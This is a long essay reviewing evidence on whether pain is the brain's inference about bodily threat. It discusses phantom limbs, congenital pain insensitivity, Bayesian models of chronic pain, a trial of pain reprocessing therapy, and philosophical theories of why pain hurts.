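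If phantom pain comes mostly from expectation, it should also respond well to suggestion, since the formula predicts the largest placebo effects when the signal is least precise. Vaso and colleagues told some patients that an injection would relieve their pain and then injected nothing. This almost never changed the phantom. One sentence from a doctor may do little to shift an expectation formed over years of pain, so this is only weak evidence against expectation as the main cause.

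A more modest inferential account remains possible. The nerve may supply the signal while the brain's model determines what it feels like, so that random firing is felt as a cramped toe or an old ulcer. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran replied to Vaso's results in a similar way. According to Nautilus' *Why Do Amputees Feel the Ache of Nothingness*, he called the choice between nerve and brain a "false dichotomy" and compared phantom pain to colour, which starts with light on the retina but depends on the brain. The comparison is good, but people also see colours in dreams, when their eyes are shut, so it leaves open whether pain always needs a signal from the nerves.

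A few cases don't fit the general pattern. *Development of Phantom Limb Pain after Femoral Nerve Block* (Siddiqui, Sifonios and colleagues, 2014) describes a 29-year-old amputee whose phantom pain began after doctors numbed a nerve in his leg. This is consistent with the formula if his brain treated the numb nerve as missing and relied more on expectation. However, the ganglia could still fire after the block, so the case isn't evidence of pain without nerve signals.

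### When the signals can't reach the brain

A better test would involve people whose ganglia can't send anything to the brain. A motorcycle accident can wrench the shoulder forward and tear the nerves of the arm out of the spinal cord, an injury called an avulsion. The person then has a numb, useless arm and also feels a phantom one. Melzack writes that this phantom is usually extremely painful, and that amputating the real arm doesn't help. In an ordinary amputation, the ganglion often survives with its connection to the cord intact, according to WikiMSK's *Deafferentation Pain*. After an avulsion, the ganglion may be damaged, and even if it fired, its signals couldn't reach the cord through the torn root.

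People with a complete break high in the spinal cord can also have severe pain in the legs and groin. The spinal neurons that would carry signals from those areas start well below the break, so their impulses can't cross it.

These cases are the best human examples of pain in a body part whose nerves send nothing to the brain, and they are much stronger evidence than the case of the builder with the nail in his boot. If the injuries are as complete as they appear, they show that pain in the arm does not require a signal from the arm.

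The central pathways in these patients are still active, though. Experiments in the 1960s showed that spinal neurons fire in abnormal bursts after they lose their normal input. Melzack also describes a patient with a broken spinal cord who had pain in the lower half of his body. Frederick Lenz recorded from the part of the patient's thalamus that normally responds to that half and found the cells bursting in the same way. The brain might infer from such bursts that the legs are in danger, but the bursts could also cause pain directly, without inference. The second explanation is simpler because it requires only a faulty relay.

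The thalamic cells also responded when someone touched the patient's head or neck, so signals from healthy skin above the injury may have been driving cells that used to serve the legs. The stroke results give reason to take this possibility seriously. Doctors could test it by numbing the skin just above the injury and asking the patient whether the pain below changes.

### Phantoms of limbs that never existed

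All these patients once had a working limb that could hurt. People born without a limb never received signals from it, so if pain is an estimate from a generative model, any model they have of that limb must come from another source.

Some people born without limbs still have phantom ones. Melzack describes an 11-year-old girl, born without forearms or hands, who did sums at school by counting on her phantom fingers. He thinks that genes largely determine the brain's network for representing the body, which he calls the neuromatrix, and that experience only modifies it. *Mapping the Invisible Hand* (Longo, Long and Haggard, 2012) mentions the alternative possibility that people build the phantom from seeing other people's bodies.

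It's hard to say how common these phantoms are. Wilkins, McGrath and colleagues, in *Phantom limb sensations and phantom limb pain in child and adolescent amputees*, report that Melzack and others (1997) found phantoms in 33% of people who were born without a limb or lost one before the age of six. They give 12% for people born without a limb and 21% for those who lost one. These figures add up to 33%, so they must be shares of the whole sample, and the rate among people born without a limb must be higher than 12%. Funk, Brugger and Shiffrar (2005) cite the same research for a rate of up to 20% in that group.

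Painful phantoms are much rarer in people who never had the limb. Funk and colleagues describe a "virtual absence" of them. Wilkins and colleagues surveyed 60 Canadians aged 8 to 18 and got these results:

| When the limb was lost | Felt a phantom | Felt pain in it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from birth | 2 of 27 | 1 of 27 |
| By the age of six | 9 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| After the age of six | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

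The one child with a painful phantom from birth rated the pain at 7 out of 10. It came about once a month, lasted minutes and felt throbbing and sore. Touching the stump could set it off, but so could dreams. The child also had stump pain, so some of the signal may have come from there.

The pattern fits a Bayesian account. A child who lost a leg at ten has had years to learn what pain in that leg is like, which a child born without the leg never had. Even if genes provide a model of the leg, they may not provide an expectation that it will hurt.

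But differences in the nerves explain the pattern equally well. A child born without a leg has usually never had a leg nerve cut, so the ganglia are less likely to fire abnormally, and there may be no signal for the brain to interpret. People born without a limb therefore differ from amputees in both their history and their nerves, and we can't tell from the survey which difference matters.

Children who lose a limb very early could help separate the effects of cut nerves from those of experience, because they have had little time to use the limb. Melzack mentions some with painful phantoms of legs they had lost before the age of two. Wilkins and colleagues had a participant who was born with a limb deficiency and later had a tiny finger bud removed. He felt phantom pain only where the bud had been, so they counted him with the surgical group. Both examples suggest that a cut nerve can cause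 phantom pain without a long history of using the limb, though the bud and the legs had presumably sent some signals before they were lost.

The numbers are too small for firm conclusions. One painful phantom in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly one in five. By a standard statistical test, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 1 in 27 and 4 in 19 about one time in seven. The contrast with children who lost a limb after the age of six is far too large to be chance, but phantoms tend to fade, and those children had had less time for theirs to fade than children born without a limb. Only about a quarter of the families that Wilkins and colleagues wrote to took part, and parents of children without phantoms may have seen little reason to reply.

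Brain research doesn't settle whether people born without a limb always have a model of it. *Novel Phenomenal Experience* describes a woman born with limbs missing who felt her phantom move when researchers stimulated her brain with a magnetic coil. *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* found no sign that stimulation could evoke a feeling of the missing hand in people who had never had a phantom. Only some people may develop such a model, or the others may have one that the coil can't activate.

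### People who have never felt pain

A person born without an arm still learns about pain from cut knees and toothache, but people with congenital insensitivity to pain can't learn about it this way. In one form, mutations in the gene SCN9A disable Nav1.7, a channel that nociceptors need to pass on their signals. People with this form feel touch normally, but injuries don't hurt them.

Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, scanned two people with this condition and four others of similar age. Each received 24 one-second jabs on the back of the right hand from a tip 0.2 millimetres wide. Both groups rated the strength of the sensation similarly, at 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The comparison group rated the pain 3.2 on average, while the two patients felt none. Yet the thalamus, insula and cingulate cortex were active in both patients, and the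 researchers found no significant difference in activity between the groups.

A comparison of two people with four could easily miss a real difference. But the two patients are enough to show that a person can have activity in all these regions without being in pain. This further weakens the brain-scan evidence from hypnosis, though it doesn't show that every brain measure of pain is useless. In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, Tor Wager, who developed the neurologic pain signature, objects that Salomons and colleagues didn't isolate the activity related to pain. He would have measured how the response changed as the stimulus grew stronger, and compared that change between the groups.

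Someone who can't feel pain can still see a burn on their hand and know that burns are dangerous, yet the burn doesn't hurt. This raises the same difficulty for the threat account as the man who learns that an artery could burst. A defender can again reply that the nerves aren't signaling, or can say that the person's generative model never learned to connect injury with pain. The second reply implies that a brain has to receive pain signals before it can infer pain without them.

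Two reports make that answer less certain. Wheeler and colleagues (2014) described neuropathic pain (pain from nerve damage) in a patient with the condition, and Minett and colleagues (2015) reported that the opioid blocker naloxone restored pain. Naloxone doesn't repair the missing channel, so if it can restore pain, some nociceptive signal must still be getting through, and the body's own opioids must be helping to suppress it. People with the condition would then have some nociceptive input, though less than other people.

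The reports would also mean that a brain can produce pain on the first occasion, without having learned how. That is less surprising than it sounds, since every baby has to feel pain for a first time. It suggests that the capacity for pain is largely inborn, even if people have to learn to expect it in particular situations. (A person who has never been in pain may also struggle to say whether a new sensation is pain, so reports of this kind need careful interpretation.)

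### Lost signals and signals that never came

Pain is common in people who have lost the input from a limb and rare in people who never had that input. The table shows how the groups differ.

| Group | Earlier pain signals from the part | Signals from its nerves now | Pain there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amputees | Yes | Often, from the ganglia | Common |
| People with torn-out nerve roots | Yes | None, if the tear is complete | Common |
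| People born without the limb | No | None from the missing part | Rare |
| People without working Nav1.7 | Few or none | Few or none | Almost always absent |

Amputees' ganglia may still be firing, so comparing amputees with people born without a limb doesn't isolate the effect of having once had a working one. People with torn-out nerve roots are a better comparison. Their brains get no more input from the arm than the brain of someone born without one, yet they are often in severe pain. This suggests that something left over from the years when the arm worked keeps the pain going.

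An experiment on rats suggests that such a trace can form within minutes. Melzack's students injected dilute formalin under the skin of the paw, which causes pain for about five minutes and then, after a pause, for about another hour. Anaesthetic in the paw abolished the second period of pain if given before the first period, but only partly reduced it if given afterwards. A few minutes of nociceptive signals had apparently changed the nervous system enough for some pain to continue when the nerve was blocked.

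The trace may not be an expectation, however. The formalin may have left neurons in the spinal cord more excitable, and tearing out a nerve root injures the cord itself, which could make its neurons fire regardless of what the person had learned. People born without an arm have no such injury. There is fairly strong evidence that pain is more common in people who have lost a limb than in people born without it, but only weak evidence that a learned model of pain explains the difference. Which explanation is right matters because an emulation copied from an adult brain would inherit that brain's history.

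Babies whose arm nerves tear during a difficult birth could help distinguish between the explanations. They have much the same injury as the motorcyclist but almost no history of pain in the arm. Many of them should grow up with a painful phantom if the injury matters, but few should if the history does. The comparison would be imperfect because a newborn's nervous system may recover from the injury in ways that an adult's can't.

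## Chronic pain: learned expectations and trials that try to change them

Tabor and colleagues think phantom limb pain persists because an amputee can't check on the missing limb. Most people with chronic pain, meaning pain that outlasts any injury, still have the back or knee that hurts, and its nerves still reach the brain. Yet *Effect of Pain Reprocessing Therapy vs Placebo and Usual Care* (Ashar, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) reports that doctors can't identify a definite cause in the body in about 85% of chronic back pain cases.

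If an expectation keeps chronic pain going, something must stop experience from correcting that expectation. If felt pain is a weighted average of the expected pain and the body's signal, someone who expects a pain of 70 and keeps getting a signal of 10 should feel less than they expected, expect less the next time, and end up near 10. Theorists have suggested that the brain misreads the evidence of recovery or learns too little from it, or that patients avoid the movements that would provide it.

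### Reading harmless sensations as pain

*Why Harmless Sensations Might Hurt in Individuals with Chronic Pain* (Hechler, Endres and Thorwart, 2016) describes Sarah, a 13-year-old whose abdomen has hurt for over a year, since a severe inflammation. Whenever she notices a sensation there, she stops what she is doing and may lie down or take a painkiller. Hechler and colleagues propose that she is already in pain, because her brain infers pain from a harmless sensation. Another explanation is that she has learned to fear pain and acts early to prevent it.

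Two terms in Bayes' rule could be responsible. The prior might be too high, perhaps because of the original illness, painful experiences in infancy or anxious parents. The likelihood might also have changed. If Sarah has learned that a grumbling stomach goes with pain, her brain may treat grumbling as evidence of it. (As in Büchel's version of the rule, "pain" here has to mean something wrong with the body, since it is supposed to cause the sensations.)

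Suppose that a harmless sensation occurs 20% of the time when something is wrong and 90% of the time when nothing is. A healthy person puts the chance that something is wrong at 20% beforehand, and Sarah puts it at 90%. These figures come from Eckert, Pabst and Endres (2022), in *A Bayesian model for chronic pain*, who turned Hechler's idea into a simulation. After one harmless sensation, the healthy person's estimate is:

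0.2 × 0.2 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 ÷ 0.76 = 5%

Sarah's is:

0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.27 = 67%

With the raised prior, Sarah thinks that something is probably wrong. But the posterior becomes the next prior, so a second harmless sensation lowers her estimate to 31% and a third lowers it to 9%. A raised prior could therefore explain a morning of pain, but not a year of it on its own. If the sensation is equally common whether or not anything is wrong, however, it carries no information, and Sarah's estimate stays at 90% however often she feels it. In this model, pain lasts mainly because the likelihood has changed.

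Hechler and colleagues add that Sarah may strengthen the sensations by rubbing or tensing her stomach, which makes them fit her prediction of pain better. They acknowledge that evidence for this kind of active inference is scarce, and they present no data from patients. The closest support for a raised prior is a study they cite, in which people with fibromyalgia had stronger brain responses while waiting for a laser pulse than people with arthritis or no pain. But someone who hurts most days has good reason to expect pain, so a high expectation could be a result of chronic pain as easily as a cause.

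### A simulated patient

In Eckert's model, the body is at each moment in one of two states, pain or no pain, which the brain can't observe directly. The brain receives a signal that is either noxious or harmless, and infers the state from that signal, its prior and its assumptions about how one state leads to another. The model adjusts its settings after each run of 20 moments, which Eckert and colleagues compare to a night's sleep after a day's experience.

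A simulated healthy person had a 20% expectation of pain, fairly reliable signals and the assumption that pain usually passes. A simulated patient had a 90% expectation, unreliable signals and the assumption that a pain-free moment leads to pain 70% of the time. For 40 days, both received noxious signals early in the day and harmless ones later. The healthy person's inferred probability of pain rose during the noxious signals and fell sharply during the harmless ones. The patient's stayed close to its maximum throughout, and even 40 days of only harmless signals hardly reduced it.

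This looks like chronic pain, and like allodynia, in which harmless stimuli hurt. However, the result follows closely from the simulation's settings. With them, a patient who became certain that the pain had gone would still expect a 70% chance of its returning a moment later. The simulation shows that someone with such a model of the body would stay in pain, but not whether patients have such a model or how they would acquire it. Eckert and colleagues say that they can't draw definite conclusions about the real process.

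Eckert and colleagues also simulated exposure therapy, in which a patient gradually does the things they fear. The simulated patient received ten sessions of harmless signals. When noxious signals were equally likely with and without pain, the therapy produced only a slight dip in the probability of pain. When the patient could tell the two states apart, the probability fell faster and stayed low for longer. They conclude that some patients may need to relearn what their sensations mean before exposure can help. However, they fixed the patient's assumptions about how long relief lasts, and a successful therapy would presumably change those too.

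Eckert's patient gives bodily signals too little weight, but Tabor and Burr describe one who gives them too much. A person with a sore knee firmly expects movement to cause harm, and the brain treats tiny fluctuations in the knee's signals as reliable confirmation. When an X-ray shows nothing wrong, the patient suspects that the doctor has missed something. Either kind of weighting could keep pain going, so a theory that allows both needs a way to find out which applies. One test would be to compare how far cues shift pain in patients and in healthy people. Cues should affect patients more if they discount their nerve signals, and less if they trust those signals too much.

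### Learning from confirmation

Even a person who reads each signal correctly may learn from it selectively. Marieke Jepma and others looked for this bias in healthy volunteers, in a study summarised in the University of Amsterdam's *Expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (2018). *Hacking the Predictive Mind* describes the method, in which volunteers first saw geometric shapes paired with drawings of thermometers showing a high or low reading. They then received painful heat after each shape, and rated how much pain they expected and how much they felt. The heat was the same after every shape. In a second experiment, according to Science News Explores' *Expecting pain?*, the researchers varied the heat, so a shape paired with a high reading might come before mild pain.

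Volunteers felt more pain after the "hot" shapes, and that pain then raised their expectations for the next trial. A false expectation can therefore partly confirm itself. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* points out that this only slows learning, unless pain depends entirely on expectation. Suppose the signal is 50, a person expects 70, and the pain they feel is the average of the two. If they move their expectation halfway towards the pain they feel on each trial, it falls to 65, then 61, then 58. If the pain matched the signal instead, their expectation would fall to 60, then 55, then 52.5. Both sequences approach 50.

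Jepma's other finding could explain why an expectation never becomes accurate. Volunteers learned more from outcomes that confirmed what they believed about the cue. After a "hot" shape, they changed their expectations more when the pain was worse than expected than when it was milder, and after a "cool" shape they did the reverse. Suppose the pain is either 40 or 60, equally often and in random order, and someone corrects half of each error when the pain is worse than expected but only a tenth when it is milder. Their expectation will hover around 57 indefinitely, although the pain averages 50.

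The basic formula doesn't predict this bias, because it corrects equally for errors in both directions. A more elaborate Bayesian model might predict it, since someone who is sure what a cue means could treat a contrary outcome as a fluke. Jepma gives the example of a patient who expects walking to hurt after surgery, finds that it doesn't, and dismisses this as a coincidence instead of a sign of recovery.

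In other experiments, people do revise their beliefs about cues. In *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception*, the researchers told volunteers that the cues were always truthful, but in the model that best explained the pain ratings, volunteers updated each cue's meaning from the stimuli they received. Jepma says only that the bias "possibly" plays an important role in chronic pain. Her volunteers had known the shapes only over a series of trials, whereas patients may have held their beliefs for years.

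### Avoiding the evidence

An expectation can also survive because the patient never tests it. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, simulate someone who may have recovered from an injury and has to decide whether to do something demanding, such as fetching groceries. The person doesn't know whether the injury has healed and has only a probability that it hasn't. The model treats this probability as the strength of their continuing pain. Each choice has a payoff that depends on the truth:

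| Choice | Still injured | Healed |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding activity | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Test the injured part | −4 | 0 |
| Do nothing for now | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Activity can do an injured person enough harm that caution makes sense. In the model by Mahajan and colleagues, someone who had to choose immediately between activity and rest should rest if the chance of still being injured is above 29%. Testing the injury, for example by putting weight on a leg, reduces the uncertainty and can be worth some pain. The researchers think this is why people prod and flex sore places. Doing nothing also provides some information, but with the model's settings it takes about 36 observations to learn as much as from one test.

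The researchers then simulated a person who had healed without knowing it. With the payoffs in the table, the person tested the injury and learned that it had healed. When the researchers raised the penalty for testing an injured part from 4 to 16, the person preferred to do nothing. The belief in an injury then faded much more slowly, and the person more often ended up resting. Starting with an exaggerated belief in the injury also prolonged the pain. In the model, the brief pain of a test depends on how likely the person thinks an injury is, so even someone who has healed feels it.

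This person draws reasonable conclusions from too little evidence, unlike Eckert's patient, who has plenty of evidence but can't use it. The model may also explain why sciatica patients who start with muscle weakness tend to recover better, even though weakness is a worse symptom. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that returning strength is an unusually clear sign of healing.

Psychologists have long argued that fear of pain leads people to avoid movement, and that avoidance leads to disability. Mahajan and colleagues' new model adds a calculation of when avoidance stops people from learning that they have recovered. But they chose the payoffs rather arbitrarily and haven't fitted the model to patients. Injuries never heal or get worse during a simulation, and the simulation ends as soon as the person chooses rest, so the model can't show whether avoidance would sustain pain for months or years.

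### A trial of pain reprocessing therapy

If beliefs about injury keep pain going, changing them should relieve it. Pain reprocessing therapy teaches patients that their pain is the brain's false alarm about danger to the body. Ashar and colleagues tested it on 151 people in Boulder, Colorado, whose back pain had lasted ten years on average. They excluded people whose leg pain was worse than their back pain, which can indicate a trapped nerve.

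The researchers randomly assigned 50 of the patients to the therapy. Each patient spent an hour online with a doctor, who reviewed any existing scans and explained why the pain probably came from the brain. The patient then had eight one-hour sessions with a therapist over four weeks. The therapists went through evidence for this explanation from each patient's case and helped patients reinterpret the sensations as harmless, first while sitting still and then while making movements they feared. The therapists also worked with patients on difficult emotions.

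Another 51 patients had a salt-water injection where their back hurt most. They knew it was salt water and had watched two videos about how placebos can relieve pain even when people know they are getting one. The other 50 continued with their usual care. In the table, "nearly pain-free" means a rating of 0 or 1 out of 10. The five-year figures come from Scimex's *Pain reprocessing therapy could help those with mild chronic back pain*.

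| | Therapy | Open placebo | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pain before | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Average pain after treatment | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Average pain a year later | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Pain-free or nearly so after treatment | 66% | 20% | 10% |
| Pain-free or nearly so after five years | Over half | 26% | 36% |

These results are surprising because psychological treatments usually reduce chronic back pain only a little. Patients who dropped out count as failures in the 66% figure. Twenty of the therapy patients already had spinal scans, and every scan showed at least one abnormality, with a median of four. The study's doctor judged that none of these abnormalities was causing the pain.

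After five years, the therapy's advantage over usual care had fallen from 56 percentage points to somewhere above 14, as the share of usual-care patients who were pain-free or nearly so rose from 10% to 36%. Some of these patients may have recovered without help, and others may have found similar treatment. After the first month, the researchers had also given the usual-care group a workbook and access to a website about unlearning pain.

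### Why the patients improved

The trial could not be blinded. The therapy patients knew they were getting the new treatment and spent about nine hours with people who believed in it, while the placebo patients had two videos and an injection they knew to be inert. The doctor and both therapists were also authors of the study. According to Scimex, Ashar has since received fees from the Pain Reprocessing Therapy Center for training clinicians. Enthusiasm and attention could account for part of the difference between the groups, though this doesn't mean the results are wrong.

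Patients may have changed how they report pain rather than how much they feel. This is a particular worry because the therapy teaches them to reinterpret the sensations they are later asked to rate. A patient who has come to regard an ache as harmless might stop calling it pain. But the improvement lasted for years, and the therapy patients' disability scores fell from 24 to 10 out of 100, while the other groups scored 19 and 21 after treatment. The therapy patients' anxiety improved no more than the placebo group's, whereas people merely trying to please the researchers might have reported improvements in everything. They could also have guessed, though, that pain mattered most.

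During the brain scans, a device pressed on patients' backs, and the therapy reduced the resulting pain by 13 points out of 100 more than the placebo did. Activity related to this pain also fell in the middle of the cingulate cortex and part of the prefrontal cortex compared with placebo, and in the anterior insula compared with usual care. The effects were modest, and some did not survive a stricter statistical correction. The anterior insula also responds to surprise and to waiting for pain, so the scans don't settle whether its activity fell because patients felt less pain or because they were less afraid.

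Ashar and colleagues tried to find out whether changed beliefs caused the relief, using a questionnaire that measures both the belief that pain means injury and the fear of movement. In the therapy group, people whose scores fell more had more pain relief (a correlation of 0.44). Early changes in the score statistically accounted for later differences in pain between the groups. But early changes in pain accounted equally for later differences in the score, and people naturally worry less about a back that has stopped hurting. Changes in catastrophising, the tendency to dwell on pain and expect the worst, had no such relationship with relief.

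*Reattribution to Mind-Brain Processes and Recovery From Chronic Back Pain* (Ashar, Lumley and colleagues, 2023) used data from the same trial to examine patients' own descriptions of what caused their pain. *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms*, which classifies the therapy as a form of exposure, reports that patients' shift from blaming the body to blaming the mind or brain helped explain their relief, but so did avoiding activity less. If patients began to move more, they may have strengthened stiff or weak muscles, which could relieve pain without the brain revising any estimate of danger.

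Beliefs about threat probably help to maintain some people's chronic back pain. The evidence comes from fairly active, well-educated patients with mild to moderate pain, and it doesn't show that the brain uses Bayes' rule. The questionnaires measured whether patients believed that pain meant injury, not how much pain they expected or how precise that expectation was. Telling patients that their pain isn't dangerous also implies that it can go away, so the trial can't show whether they felt less pain because they felt less threatened or, more simply, because they expected less pain. Nobody recorded from the nerves in the patients' backs, so we can't rule out that the therapy changed how their brains responded to a weak but real signal.

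There is still little independent evidence. Several later papers report on the same Boulder patients. *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging* (Ashar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that the salt-water injection itself relieved pain more than usual care after a month. *Auditory Hyperresponsivity in Chronic Back Pain* examines the patients' responses to sound. *Book of Posters* describes a pain clinic in Kingston, Ontario, that has started its own programme. Of the 19 patients referred to it, 17 completed the course, but there was no comparison group.

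A more informative trial would give one group of patients the explanation without the feared movements, another the movements without the explanation, and a third both. All three groups would have equally enthusiastic therapists and equal time with them. Before each movement, patients would predict how much it would hurt and how sure they were. Under Mahajan's model, the movements alone should often be enough because they supply the missing evidence, but under Eckert's they should do little for patients who haven't yet learned what their sensations mean. Activity monitors could show whether patients who received only the explanation improved without moving more. Researchers could also check whether patients who report less pain take fewer painkillers. The Boulder trial found no effect on opioid use, but only nine of its patients were taking opioids at the start.

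## Why an estimate of threat should hurt

An estimate of threat doesn't hurt merely because it is an estimate of threat, or because a Bayesian calculation produced it. Pain reprocessing therapy teaches patients to regard their pain as a false alarm, but a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast isn't in pain. Weather forecasters combine predictions with new measurements, weighting each by its precision. Some use relatives of the Kalman filter, the calculation that best fitted people's pain ratings in the experiment by Onysk and colleagues. A forecasting program could predict a hurricane that will destroy the computer it runs on, and presumably it would feel nothing.

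Being conscious of the threat isn't enough either, since the man who learns that an artery could burst feels no pain. A theory of pain therefore has to explain why some estimates are felt at all and why some of those hurt. Philosophers use the term "explanatory gap" for the difficulty of explaining what an experience is like from an objective description of the brain.

### Pain as a signal for learning

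In *Pain: A Precision Signal for Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Seymour (2019) argues that pain is the signal from which we learn to avoid harm. A child who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away, which limits the burn, but she benefits far more from leaving stoves alone afterwards. Seymour distinguishes this signal from the sensation of heat, much as the reward value of food is distinct from its taste.

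Learning from harm is difficult when the harm comes at the end of a series of actions, because any of them could have been the mistake. Reinforcement learning, a method from engineering and psychology, deals with this by predicting an amount of pain at every step and correcting each prediction by an error:

error = pain received + pain predicted at the next step − pain predicted at this step

Suppose five steps lead to a pain of 10. The child predicts no pain at first and corrects half of each error. After the first burn, she predicts a pain of 5 at the last step. On her second attempt, the fourth step leads to one that now predicts pain, so her prediction at the fourth step rises to 2.5. By the fifth attempt, even the first step gives a slight warning. (A real child might need only one burn, because people also learn by thinking about what happened.)

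One difference between pain and a weather forecast is therefore that pain changes what an animal does now and in the future, while a forecasting program works the same way whatever it predicts. Seymour's account also makes predictions that the weighted average doesn't. A brief pain should hurt more when the person is uncertain, will have time to use what they learn, and can control what happens, because there is then more to gain from learning. Constant pain should instead decrease while the person is learning how to get relief. Seymour cites experiments in which it did, when relief was uncertain but people could control it.

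However, a signal like this might work without hurting. Seymour cites simulations in which artificial agents with several interacting learning systems learned more safely than agents with a single system or a conventional controller. These agents have an internal signal that teaches them to avoid harm, but few people would accept that they are in pain. If they are not, pain must involve something more than such a signal.

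Seymour accepts that the body may use several teaching signals, and that those behind fast reflexes may be unconscious. He connects conscious pain with the slower system that reasons and plans. He argues that conscious pain must influence at least this system, since anyone who had felt pain would choose to avoid it, even if the feeling were only a by-product of neural activity. This doesn't follow, because if the feeling had no effects of its own, the neural activity would lead to the same choice without it. The theory explains well why animals need a signal like pain, but not why they have to feel it.

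### Pain as part of regulating the body

In *An Embodied Predictive Processing Theory of Pain Experience*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Thacker (2022) argue that other theories of pain focus too much on the brain. An injury also causes inflammation, releases stress hormones and changes heart rate and blood flow. The nervous, endocrine and immune systems continually affect one another, and Kiverstein and colleagues treat them as one system that predicts the body will stay intact. In their theory, pain is the activity of this whole system when that prediction is likely to fail.

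Their explanation of why pain feels bad starts with homeostasis, the process that keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within limits. An organism that strays too far outside these limits dies, so a prediction error about them is bad for the organism as well as surprising. The forecasting program does nothing to keep itself running, so even a hurricane that threatens its own computer isn't bad for it in this sense.

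In active inference, preferences of this kind enter the mathematics as prior beliefs. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, describe organisms as choosing actions partly by their "risk", meaning how far the expected results differ from the preferred ones. One calculates it by working out the following for each possible result and adding up the answers:

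expected probability × ln(expected probability ÷ preferred probability)

Suppose an animal's prior gives intact skin a probability of 99% and damaged skin 1%. An action with a 5% chance of damaging the skin has a risk of 0.04, and one with a 50% chance has a risk of 1.6. Risk measures how bad an outcome is for the animal, but a programmer could add the same calculation to a simple heating controller. Whyte and colleagues say their approach is more about the properties of systems that show signs of consciousness than about how consciousness emerges.

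The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who co-wrote the paper, also developed the theory of interoceptive inference, which holds that feelings are the brain's best guesses about the causes of signals from inside the body. When blood sugar falls unexpectedly, for example, the person feels hungry and eats, or the body draws on its fat. Pain fits this pattern, since it also prompts people to look after their bodies. But regulating the body can't be enough to produce feeling, because much of that regulation goes unnoticed. The body adjusts blood pressure all day, and many people have dangerously high blood pressure for years without feeling anything.

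Kiverstein and colleagues draw on the neuropsychologist Mark Solms to explain which needs people feel. He proposes that a need becomes conscious when it is urgent and the organism can't confidently predict that its usual responses will meet it. Routine corrections stay unconscious because their results are predictable. An injury makes the body's safety uncertain, so the prediction error gets high precision and the person feels it.

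This seems to imply that pain should fade when people know exactly what will happen and what to do. Yet a burn patient having a dressing changed for the tenth time may know both, and the procedure still hurts. The cue experiments also found no consistent effect of uncertainty on pain, though they mostly varied uncertainty about how strong a stimulus would be, not about whether the body was safe.

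Another difficulty is that Kiverstein and colleagues apply the same principle at every scale, down to single cells, which minimise prediction error by keeping their internal conditions stable. If this were enough for pain, a single cell in a dish could be in pain. They can reply that pain requires the whole system, but then the way the parts work together explains the pain, and they would need to say what is special about that arrangement.

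Hormones and inflammation also influence pain, but they might do so only by changing the signals that reach the brain. Similarly, the lens of the eye affects what a person sees without being part of the experience of seeing. Evidence that the immune system and the brain affect each other therefore doesn't show that the immune system is part of the experience of pain.

Kiverstein and colleagues ask whether all this regulation could happen without anyone feeling anything, and they don't claim to fully explain why it involves feeling. They aim to show how bodily processes could produce features of pain that people describe. For instance, a painful shoulder hurts in one place but also makes shopping and social life seem harder. If the same system regulates the body and guides action, it makes sense that pain would affect both.

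### Pain as a command

Klein (2015) argues in *What the Body Commands* that pain is a command from the body to protect one of its parts, not a description of the body. Bain (2017), in a review of the book, illustrates the idea with two people moving furniture, one of whom needs to shout "Drop your end!" rather than describe the situation. According to Fulkerson's review, Klein gives every pain the form "Keep B from E (with priority P)!" For a sprained ankle, B is the ankle, E is bearing weight, and P is the pain's intensity.

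Klein supports this with the fact that people who can't feel pain tend to die young. He attributes their deaths mainly to many small injuries that they never rest, rather than to dramatic accidents. They may know that they have hurt an ankle, but nothing makes them stay off it.

The theory is less helpful on why pain hurts, because Klein thinks pain doesn't have to hurt. He regards suffering as a response to pain, and argues that mild pains can make people shift position without feeling bad. In his last chapter, he tentatively suggests that a pain hurts when the person commands themselves not to have it. Bain doubts that intrusive urges are unpleasant in themselves, since a runner who sees a cliff edge can feel an urge to stop that isn't unpleasant. *The Imperative View of Pain* argues more generally that commands can't account for pain's unpleasantness.

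Fulkerson points out that people often know a pain is a false alarm, as with hot peppers and some back pain. They could refuse a mistaken order from another person, but rejecting the pain doesn't stop it. He thinks people often act because the pain hurts. He also objects that almost anything that motivates people can be described as a command, such as a foul smell as an order to move away or a fire alarm as an order to leave the building.

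Pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by brain damage, is important evidence that pain can be separated from its unpleasantness. People with asymbolia say they feel pain but it doesn't bother them. They also don't flinch when someone jabs an object towards them. Klein argues that this is because they no longer care about their bodies and so no longer accept the body's commands.

People with pain asymbolia feel pain but aren't bothered by it, which is hard to explain if pain is an estimate of threat. If their brains estimate a serious threat, then the estimate isn't enough to make pain hurt. If their brains don't, then they feel pain without the estimate that is supposed to be the pain. A defender of the theory could reply that the brain makes two estimates, one of the stimulus's intensity and one of the threat it poses, and that these patients have lost only the second. That is plausible,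 but it means giving up the claim that pain is a single estimate.

### What is false about a false alarm

Any theory on which pain is an inference seems to face a problem, because inferences can be wrong. Someone who sees a straight stick in water can learn that it only looks bent. But as Kiverstein and colleagues note, it makes no sense to tell people in pain that they only seem to be in pain.

The problem mostly disappears if the inference is about the body. In the story of the builder with a nail through his boot, the builder's brain may have estimated that his foot was in danger. That estimate was wrong, at least about the injury, but his pain was real. Likewise, the stick isn't bent, but the person does experience seeing a bent stick. The two cases seem different because "bent" describes the stick, while "pain" describes the experience.

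The inferential theory is therefore still tenable, provided that the brain is estimating threat or some other fact about the body. If the brain estimated pain itself, as Büchel and colleagues' version of Bayes' rule implies when taken literally, the theory would face a problem, because people could then wrongly infer that they were in pain.

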